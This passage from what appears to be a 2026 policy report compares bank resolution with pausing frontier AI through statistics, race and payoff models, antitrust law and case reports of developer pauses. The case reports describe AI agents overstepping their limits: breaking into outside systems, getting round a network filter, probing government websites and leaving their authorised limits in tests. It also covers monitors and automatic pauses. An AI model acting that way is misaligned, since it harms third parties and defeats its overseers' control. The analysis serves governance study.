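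| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share with authority missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Only 64 of the 632 incidents, about a tenth, involved physical harm, so the reply is right that physical harm is a small part of the record. But economic harm makes up only 22%. The largest group is informational harm, which includes deepfakes, defamation and misinformation. Money can compensate the victim of a fake intimate video up to a point, but the video may still circulate. Counting incidents also gives a wrongly labelled photo the same weight as a fatal crash, although one rare disaster could outweigh everything else in the database. The database also includes only harms that were reported publicly.

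The split between authority and technology is more useful for the comparison with banks. Authorities that lacked powers in 2008 needed laws that let them cancel shares and convert debts, which they could then do on paper. Similar laws for AI would address the 128 economic cases where authority was missing, but would supply what was missing in only 13 of 64 cases of physical harm.

These cases don't show that developers can't switch off their models. In many of the other 51 physical cases, the missing technology was a way to recognise the danger in time. Perez's examples are a Tesla whose cameras did not distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky in 2016, and a security robot that ran into a small child. Both machines could stop but had no means of detecting that they needed to. Of the 51 cases, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly where users harmed themselves or followed bad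 medical advice, while 15 involved cars and nine involved robots. Only six of the 30 most autonomous systems that lacked the technology were software agents, the kind of system a frontier developer would most likely have to shut down.

The coding is also less certain than the table suggests. The two models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez settled the disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance and counted the remaining doubtful cases against his own thesis. He then chose 24 difficult or serious cases on which the models had agreed, checked them, and changed the coding in five. There is no agreement figure for the choice between missing authority and missing technology. He also ran the breakdown by type of harm after registering his hypotheses, so he presents it as exploratory. Still, coding errors alone would not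 easily explain the gap between shares of 83% and 20%. The rule that assigns deepfakes to missing authority explains part of the gap, but it has little effect on the physical cases.

Companies, agencies, courts and service providers accounted for 209 of the 241 times a system was stopped, and automatic technical cut-offs for only 32. This supports bank-style planning, in which people know beforehand who will decide and who will act.

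To address irreversible harm, Perez proposes delaying when an agent's action becomes final. A payment could wait before it settles, a deleted file could stay recoverable for some time, and a message could wait for release. During the delay, an authorised person could cancel the action. An authority could then undo some AI harms, as a bail-in undoes part of a bank's debts. Perez would delay only actions whose potential harm justifies it, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous, such as when a car must brake to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

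## Economic models: who gains when one firm stops

A shutdown switch for a dangerous system is useful only if the people who control it want to use it. Economists have explained in some detail why a failing bank's owners don't want to close it, and banking law takes the decision away from them for that reason. Economic models of stopping an AI project are newer and have much less evidence behind them. In these models, a developer hesitates to stop mainly because its rivals would carry on.

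### Why sensible depositors run

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig gave the standard explanation of bank runs in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). In a simplified example, a hundred depositors each put 1 into a bank, which lends it all out. After a year the loans will be worth 110, but if the bank has to sell them today it will get only 70. Each depositor can withdraw 1 today or 1.05 in a year.

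If everybody else waits, a depositor does better by waiting too. But if everybody else withdraws, the bank sells its loans for 70, pays the first 70 people in the queue, and has nothing left for anyone who waited. Even if just 18 people withdraw, the bank has to sell about 26 of its 100 loans to pay them. The other 74 grow to slightly less than 82, which is not enough to pay the 82 remaining depositors 1 each. So anyone who expects 18 others to leave does better by leaving too, even though the loans are sound.

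Economists call this a coordination game, because each person does best by doing what the others do. It has two stable outcomes, since either everybody waits or everybody runs. Deposit insurance keeps people in the better outcome, where everybody waits. If it works perfectly, nobody runs and the insurer never pays. SVB was exposed partly because insurance covered only about 6% of its deposits.

### Why owners keep a dying bank open

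Suppose a bank has assets of 100, insured deposits of 98 and equity of 2. Its managers find an investment with an equal chance of gaining 10 or losing 14, so on average it loses 2. If it succeeds, the owners' equity rises to 12. If it fails, the assets fall to 86 and the owners lose only the 2 they had. Their equity averages 6, three times what they would have by doing nothing, so they take the bet. The insurance fund pays 12 half the time, an average loss of 6.

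If the bank had equity of 20 and deposits of 80, its owners would end up with either 30 or 6. The average, 18, is less than their equity, so they would turn the investment down. Economists call the first owners' behaviour "gambling for resurrection". Staying open can also be such a gamble, because bad loans might recover if the owners wait long enough.

The American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s is the usual example. Regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open, and some made very risky investments. Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut of the FDIC later put the total cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. Congress responded with prompt corrective action, whose 2% capital trigger takes the decision to close a bank away from its owners. Insured depositors would not force a bank to close, because their money is protected.

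An AI developer running out of money might gamble in the same way, for instance by releasing a barely tested model. But if a rich developer with a lot to lose still finds it hard to stop, something else must explain why.

### The race to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

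A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins safely, while at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which gives it a score of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives the follower s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as

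s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses 0.6 and accepts a 40% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, it chooses 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it chooses perfect safety. These choices differ because the lead changes, while the leader's attitude to risk stays the same.

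Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and more enmity between them can both raise the danger, especially when cutting corners on safety matters more than skill. They also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. In their very simple model, the first team to finish takes everything, a team can't improve safety without slowing down, and nobody can make a binding agreement. The model shows how a race could produce risks that no team wants, but its percentages don't apply outside the model.

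In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe the same pressure after a model's release. They warn that a company that withdraws a model early may fall behind rivals that care less about safety, unless the whole industry cooperates.

### Two developers and a penalty

The table shows the incentives of two developers, A and B. The numbers are invented and represent each developer's profits minus its share of the danger. Each cell lists A's result first.

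| | B continues | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| A continues | −3, −3 | +1, −6 |
| A pauses | −6, +1 | −1, −1 |

If B continues, A gets −3 by continuing and −6 by pausing. If B pauses, A gets +1 by continuing and −1 by pausing. A does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B. So both continue and get −3 each, although they would get −1 each if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike in the bank run, the only stable outcome is the one where both continue. Reassurance is enough to stop a run, but here A would continue even if it knew that B was going to pause.

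Now suppose a regulator fines any developer that continues, and the fine costs it 4.

| | B continues | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| A continues | −7, −7 | −3, −6 |
| A pauses | −6, −3 | −1, −1 |

If B continues, A now gets −6 by pausing and −7 by continuing. If B pauses, A gets −1 by pausing and −3 by continuing. Pausing is better either way, so both developers pause and nobody pays the fine.

Any penalty above 3 has the same effect as the one in the example. A penalty between 2 and 3 turns the dilemma into a coordination game, in which each developer pauses if it expects the other to pause. If the regulator catches only half the developers that continue, a penalty of 4 averages only 2, so the penalty would have to exceed 6 to work as reliably. Detection is a real problem for training and internal use, which outsiders can hardly see.

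The result also depends heavily on the numbers, and people who disagree about pausing often disagree about these. If A thought continuing alone was dangerous enough to score −2 instead of +1, it would pause whenever it trusted B to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a firm acting alone can lose less than it seems. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract talented recruits and rivals copy those practices to compete. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. This probably works well for practices that require little sacrifice, but it is less clear that it could make up for months of lost progress.

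Repeating the game can also replace the penalty. Suppose both developers pause in every round until one breaks the deal, after which both continue forever. The one that breaks it gets +1 once and then −3 in every later round, instead of −1 in every round. Breaking the deal is better for it only if it cares about each round less than half as much as the one before. But this deterrent works only if the other developer notices the breach and later rounds resemble the first. If a head start let one company's AI quickly build much better successors, later rounds might no longer matter.

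### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a related problem in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Students in groups of ten could keep their money or contribute some of it towards avoiding a disaster that would cost everyone. When groups knew exactly how much they had to contribute, most of them managed it. Every player could see that even a small shortfall would trigger the disaster, which turned the dilemma into a coordination game. When the necessary total could be anywhere between 100 and 200 units, cooperation collapsed because no player could tell whether an extra contribution would make any difference.

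Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies results of this kind to AI and writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg's results support only the claim about location. When players knew where the threshold was but not how bad the disaster would be, they cooperated about as well as they did without that uncertainty.

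That distinction is useful for AI because developers may not need to agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, but they do need some shared idea of when they are getting close to one, which they currently lack. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found that companies' published capability thresholds differ substantially, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare them or check whether a company has crossed one. They warn of a race to the bottom if there are no common minimums. Students playing for a few euros are a poor stand-in for companies with billions at stake, but it is hard to see why companies would find the uncertainty easier to deal with.

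### Other banks gain from a failure too

A bank's failure can help its rivals a great deal. People who doubt the comparison between banks and AI developers sometimes argue that a pause helps an AI developer's rivals, while a bank's failure hurts the bank, but their account of bank failure is wrong, or at least incomplete.

In the week to 15 March 2023, when SVB failed, deposits at smaller American banks fell by about $120 billion, while deposits at the 25 largest rose by about $67 billion, according to figures the Federal Reserve published that month. JPMorgan Chase, the largest, estimated that it still held about $50 billion of the new money at the end of the quarter. Buyers of the failed banks also booked gains, with HSBC recording about $1.5 billion on SVB's British business, which it bought for £1, and UBS about $29 billion on Credit Suisse. These gains are partly an accounting matter,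 since they measure how far the price fell below the recorded value of the business, and UBS had to spend a lot on restructuring.

Rivals that resembled SVB suffered. First Republic, another California bank with many wealthy customers and large uninsured deposits, lost about $100 billion in deposits that quarter. Eleven big banks placed $30 billion with it to calm the panic, although they might have hoped to win its customers. It failed anyway, and JPMorgan bought most of it.

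Larry Lang and René Stulz looked for this pattern across many industries in *Contagion and competitive intra-industry effects of bankruptcy announcements* (1992), measuring how competitors' share prices moved when a large company announced its bankruptcy. On average competitors lost about 1% of their value, and they lost more in industries with a lot of debt, or where companies' shares usually moved together. In concentrated industries with little debt, competitors gained. Banking belongs with the first group, since banks have heavy debts and similar assets. Frontier AI looks more like the second, since it has few leading companies and some of them have raised far more from shareholders than from lenders. The match is imperfect because AI companies have enormous computing contracts, and because the study was about bankruptcies, from which investors learn different things than they would from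 a pause.

Rivals gain when a bank fails as well as when an AI developer pauses, though the gain may be larger in AI. But a developer with plenty of money has to give up its position voluntarily, whereas a failing bank loses its customers because it can no longer choose to stay open.

The better comparison is with a healthy bank that turns down risky business in a boom. In July 2007 Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, told the *Financial Times* why his bank was still lending for corporate takeovers although he expected the easy money to end: "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". Citigroup needed $45 billion of public capital the following year. A living will would not have changed Prince's reasoning, but capital rules can change such reasoning because they limit all the banks at once. The first Basel agreement of 1988 had two stated aims, to make banks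 sounder and to reduce unfair competition between banks from different countries. Most proposals for a joint AI slowdown resemble capital rules more than living wills.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

If the table is roughly right, companies should hesitate to promise that they will stop whatever their rivals do. Their policies bear this out.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

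Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection. It argued that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

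This argument is reasonable for one company on its own, because if a rival already sells an unguarded model that can help make weapons, a second one adds less harm than the first. But every company can make the same argument about the others, and each decides for itself whether a rival has crossed the line. Mengesha adds that the clause only relaxes Anthropic's commitments, although a conditional promise could also have improved protection. A clause could reward cooperation by tightening a company's safeguards whenever a rival tightened its own, but none of these clauses does that.

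Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite went further. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The delays it still promises therefore depend on which of three competitive scenarios it is in.

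The new rule is close to the leader's choice in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the size of a team's lead limits how careful it can be. One can read the rule as a broken promise or as an admission that Anthropic would never have kept the old one. Either way, customers and regulators must now know both the danger and the size of Anthropic's lead to tell whether it would stop. In November, Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts other sites' articles.

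Amodei had already written in September that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom and make AI's risks more acute (his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is mostly about slowing down together). The Decoder's *frontier ai developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that employees of rival companies said in their July appeal to the US government that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the appeal.

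### Agreeing to pause, and the law against agreements

The most direct remedy is for developers to stop together. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, which pause related work too. They study the problem, and each resumes once it meets agreed safety conditions. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought a laboratory should pause development if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That shows support for pausing in principle, but the respondents didn't have to say what they would do if a rival refused.

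The scheme has four versions. In the weakest, developers pause only because of public pressure. In the others, they sign an agreement, hire the same auditor and commit to pausing when it finds a problem, or are legally required to pause. Only the legal requirement clearly avoids the next difficulty.

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement to limit output without asking whether it did any good. A pact between leading AI companies to hold back new models might look like such an agreement. Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and said that such arguments belonged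 in Congress.

The suspicion has some basis, because competitors who can agree to delay dangerous products can also agree to delay expensive safety features. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay equipment that would have reduced smog. They settled without admitting it.

Developers could probably share test methods and warnings about specific dangers lawfully, since courts tend to weigh the benefits of technical standards against their harm to competition. An agreement to stop carries more legal risk. Companies can lawfully ask the government to impose a pause on all of them, and Congress could create an exemption, as it did in a similar way in the Defense Production Act. That law gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence. So an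 industry that wants to pause together mostly needs a public authority to order or approve the pause, and the same authority could penalize companies that break it.

### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits, and that they base these partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A token is a word or a piece of one. If a model gives probability p₁ to the first correct token in a passage, p₂ to the second, and so on for N tokens, then

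log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test and GPT-4 about 0.91, where a lower score means better predictions. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is normal, the typical probability these models gave the right token rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.7, or a probability of about 50%. He wants developers to promise not to cross a limit until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

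This would give developers a line they could all see, which the students in the uncertain game lacked. But the danger might not start at the agreed line. The students cooperated because they knew that missing the target would cause a disaster, whereas a developer that crossed 0.70 would know only that it had broken an agreement. Pachocki says he doesn't know which new abilities to expect.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, and the formula's numerator is 100 for both, the one that splits the passage into 125 tokens scores 0.80 and the one that splits it into 150 scores 0.67, which is beyond the proposed danger zone. OpenAI employees replied that it would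 be easy to adjust for this, for example by measuring per word. Since OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, developers would also need a common test that none of them had trained on, and probably an independent party to keep it secret.

In the comments on that post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that a company could deliberately worsen its score without losing much useful ability. He adds that a limit on a model's first stage of training would leave later stages unrestricted, and that companies would keep discovering better methods while they waited. He would prefer a cap on computing power. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives but agrees that a limit on the first stage is not enough. Pachocki also lists some weaknesses, including that longer reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity.

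Publishing OpenAI's figures also gives competitors a clearer view of its position, which Pachocki accepts because he considers the urgency more important. In the race model, this knowledge increases the danger, because a follower can work out exactly how much safety it must give up to win. If limits were enforceable, the same information would help everyone check that the others were complying, so whether disclosure helps depends on having some enforcement.

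So far there isn't any. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports the idea, but Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a date. The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, observes that they proposed no enforcement and no role for government. A limit like this changes none of the numbers in the two-developer table.

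Mengesha suggests a way to make companies pay for breaking a promise without fining them. Companies would file plans with a public authority stating what they would do in given scenarios, and post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. A bond worth 4 to the company would have the same effect as the penalty, as long as all the developers posted one.

### Amodei's waiting period

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes five principles for legislation that Amodei proposed on 30 November. The most novel would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and the developer could use the model for safety work in the meantime. Another principle would let an agency block the training or use of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements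 in safety. Amodei gave no values for the thresholds.

Suppose a developer finishes a new frontier model every 120 days and immediately sets each one to work on its successor. The proposed law would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, so the newest model could help for only 30 to 60 days of each cycle. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which would leave 106 days in this example. A wait this much shorter than 90 days is about what one would expect from a company that has to act before its rivals do.

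A law that made every developer wait equally would leave the leader's advantage roughly intact. But if only models that advanced the frontier had to wait, the law would mainly slow the leader, and a close rival could catch up. In the race model, a smaller lead means less safety. Drafters could avoid this by fixing a capability level in advance and requiring each developer to wait when it reached that level.

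Amodei would also require outside evaluation, modelled partly on bank supervision. The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's and could check whether a developer was keeping to the wait. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that companies can't be left to regulate themselves because a single company that breaks its word could endanger the public.

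Some critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, responded by calling for a ban. A ban is meant to remove the option to continue, though it would also need enforcement.

### Whether joint rules protect the leaders

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes the opposite complaint in remarks that Freedom Bunker quotes. He argues that rules for companies that can afford large legal teams let the leading firms write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also thinks Amodei has said too little about who would control the officials with the power to order a shutdown.

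Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier companies, so a small start-up would be exempt at first. Once it reached the frontier, it would have to comply, and it would have fewer staff than Anthropic to deal with auditors. A joint slowdown also tends to keep companies in their current order, which benefits whoever is ahead.

Banking offers some evidence on how much such rules keep newcomers out. Well over 100 new American banks opened each year before the financial crisis, and almost none opened in the years after it, when regulation became much stricter. In *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2016), Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich of the Federal Reserve estimated that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because the economy was weak and low interest rates made banking less profitable. The rules may have caused up to a quarter of it. The estimate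 comes from an industry with thousands of firms, so it is weak evidence of how rules would affect a field with half a dozen leaders, but it is a reason to doubt that regulation alone explains a lack of new firms.

### Whether joint rules favour China

InfoCom reports that President Trump has used the risk of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules. The table shows why this objection is serious. Suppose A is American, B is Chinese, and only A faces the penalty of 4. B still continues because its payoffs haven't changed. A pauses because it gets −6 by pausing and −7 by continuing. Each got −3 without the law, so the law leaves A 3 worse off and B 4 better off. A penalty on one side can therefore be worse for that side than no penalty.

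How much worse depends on the size of the lead. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead if all progress stopped. The real loss would be smaller because people and older models could keep working, but the wait would apply again to every new model.

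Amodei's answer is to combine the domestic rules with export controls. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, block remote access to data centres from there, and better protect model weights and trade secrets. If these measures worked, a Chinese developer would gain less from an American pause, but the measures might also give China less reason to accept its own limits. Stein-Perlman worries that theft could undo the arrangement, because the better methods American companies find while waiting would be worth stealing.

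Banking regulators faced a version of this problem in the 1980s, when American banks complained that stricter capital rules would help their Japanese competitors. The United States and Britain agreed on common standards in January 1987, and within about eighteen months the other leading financial centres, including Japan, had joined the Basel agreement. Foreign banks needed access to New York and London, which gave the two governments bargaining power. Advanced chips might give the United States similar bargaining power with China, but only if it were willing to offer some of them in exchange for a verified slowdown, and Amodei wants to withhold them.

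thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows and asks him a more basic question, whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone. Amodei has called a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but he also believes that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. A joint rule could deal with the fear about other states. If the benefits make continuing better for everybody, though, the numbers in the table are wrong, and the two developers are not in a dilemma at all.

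## Case reports: pauses that AI developers chose in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused part of their work four times between August and November 2026 without a government order, even though in the race models a developer that stops alone mostly helps its rivals. These pauses resemble the recovery stage of a bank's troubles, when the board is still in charge and chooses its own remedy. Most of what is known about them originally came from the two companies.

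| Made public | Developer | What stopped | Position at the end of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | One late stage of training for its newest models | Ended |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Some hacking tests and riskier training exercises | Training pause lasted several weeks; unclear whether the tests resumed |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Much of the work on its most capable models, then a planned release | No clear end |
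| 26 October | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | Due to end in January |

### Two weeks at OpenAI

The August pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its own agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Other research continued.

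OpenAI decided on its own to pause. In June it had argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules for AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The pause was compatible with that position, since a company can stop its own work while it waits for rules, but OpenAI alone chose when the pause should end.

The two-week figure is incomplete. OpenAI had already suspended part of its internal work on Astra on 7 August, and *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It began releasing Astra six days after that run restarted, so the visible loss was small. The loss might be greater in later models, but OpenAI does not publish accounts that would let anyone estimate it.

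Meta released an open-weight model that month, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026), while Anthropic was pausing some of its own work. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published reports on the break-in in August, but they investigated what the agents had done, and OpenAI is the only source for the dates of its pause.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also brought in a monitoring tool that should alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and that triggers an automatic pause if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Like the capital rules for American banks, the tool sets a deadline in advance and leaves managers less room to put off a decision. But it deals with one alert at a time and wouldn't determine when OpenAI should stop developing a model.

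### Anthropic's hacking tests

Anthropic's summer pause came after some of its models got into outside organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had switched off the models' normal safeguards for these tests. In at least one case, the problem involved a third party's test environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

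On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Product teams stopped developing new features. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and researchers switched from pretraining, the first stage of training, to safeguards. Fortune dates the engineers' move from April, well before Anthropic disclosed the break-ins in July, so the break-ins can't fully explain the move unless the company knew about them much earlier.

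Halting the tests removes the danger that one will spill onto the internet, but it also leaves the company knowing less about what its models can do, and a safety framework depends on that knowledge. A bank supervisor would be alarmed if a bank stopped calculating its capital because the calculation had caused an accident. The halt may have been fairly narrow, since NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* mentions only "certain pre-release cybersecurity evaluations", in which case the company would have lost much less information.

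Anthropic had clearer rules for ending the staff reassignments than either company had for ending the other pauses. Each team had to meet certain security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. An undercapitalised bank must also meet set criteria before its restrictions are lifted, but here Anthropic both set the criteria and judged whether its teams had met them. It is unclear whether the suspended evaluations have resumed.

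The feature freeze may have cost Anthropic some sales, and its revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. But OpenAI started releasing Astra three days after Anthropic's announcement, and nobody can separate the effect of the freeze from the effects of other events.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that METR's researchers were inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so they could in principle have observed the pause. They were measuring the company's speed, which had nearly doubled in a year. The pause did not visibly slow Anthropic down.

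### OpenAI's September stop and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further a month after its first announcement. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round a network filter and contacted a chatbot outside the company, and OpenAI stopped that run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By 25 September OpenAI had announced a wider pause. The Associated Press linked it instead to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Both accounts could be right, since a company might tolerate one incident and stop after several.

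OpenAI's wording leaves the scope of its pause unclear. It promised to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running an existing model, and tool use means letting it act through other software, such as a web browser. If "with tool-use" applies to everything on the list, ordinary pretraining on text could continue. If it applies only to inference, the pause covered all other training of those models. The press took the announcement to mean that training had stopped.

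On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal safety tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Outsiders could not check the tests, though a company has little reason to invent a defect in its own product. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a developer giving up something it was about to sell.

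OpenAI's rivals carried on. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident in OpenAI's training run. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that month that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, although he also said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security. Around the end of October, thezvi considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available. Anthropic must have built it before OpenAI stopped, so the pause did not create the rival model, but it did prevent OpenAI from responding in October.

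OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it gave no date. thezvi was already looking ahead to a version 6.2 of Astra, which suggests that OpenAI had restarted some training by then or that the pause had never covered all of it. It is unclear whether the company has formally ended the pause. A European authority that suspends a failing bank's payments has to publish the terms, and the suspension soon expires. A duty to publish an end date, or at least to announce the end, would have been a very small burden on OpenAI.

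### Anthropic's delay before the next model

The closest test of the banking comparison is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model. The company says no accident forced the decision, which concerned its most valuable future product. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" for the next generation of models. Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its makers intend.

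Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some protection in making such a choice. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Anthropic explains in its filing that a trust whose members should have no financial stake will generally elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. It also warns that its duties as a public benefit corporation may conflict with financial performance and affect the value of its shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Few bank boards have comparable permission to give up profits for the public good.

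Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. According to Freedom Bunker, the pause on releases will last until the company is better at flagging misuse. Existing products stayed on sale, and new versions of Fable and Mythos had come out on 9 November. Amodei writes in a footnote to the essay that smaller-scale work continues and will let Anthropic recover some of the lost progress, though far from all of it.

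For 14 days, Anthropic's staff may use a new frontier model for safety, security or alignment work, but not to improve the abilities of its successors. Anthropic calls this rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait over time. The rule is a small version of the wait that Amodei wants from Congress.

If the delay runs from November to January and lasts exactly six weeks, pretraining was originally due to start on or after 20 November, no more than ten days before Amodei's essay of 30 November. An earlier original date would make the delay longer than the six-week minimum. A date of 1 November, for example, would mean a delay of nearly nine weeks or more.

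The delay is still costing Anthropic money, so the total can only be guessed. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, which suggests that a late model is expensive. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic takes in about $7.7 billion every six weeks. If the new model would have raised sales by a fifth and comes out six weeks late, the company would lose roughly $1.5 billion in sales, or a little over 1% of its cash and short-term investments. The real loss could be quite different, but it would have to be many times larger to threaten the company.

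Amodei calls the loss of six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. Anthropic had previously accepted a longer delay. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months.

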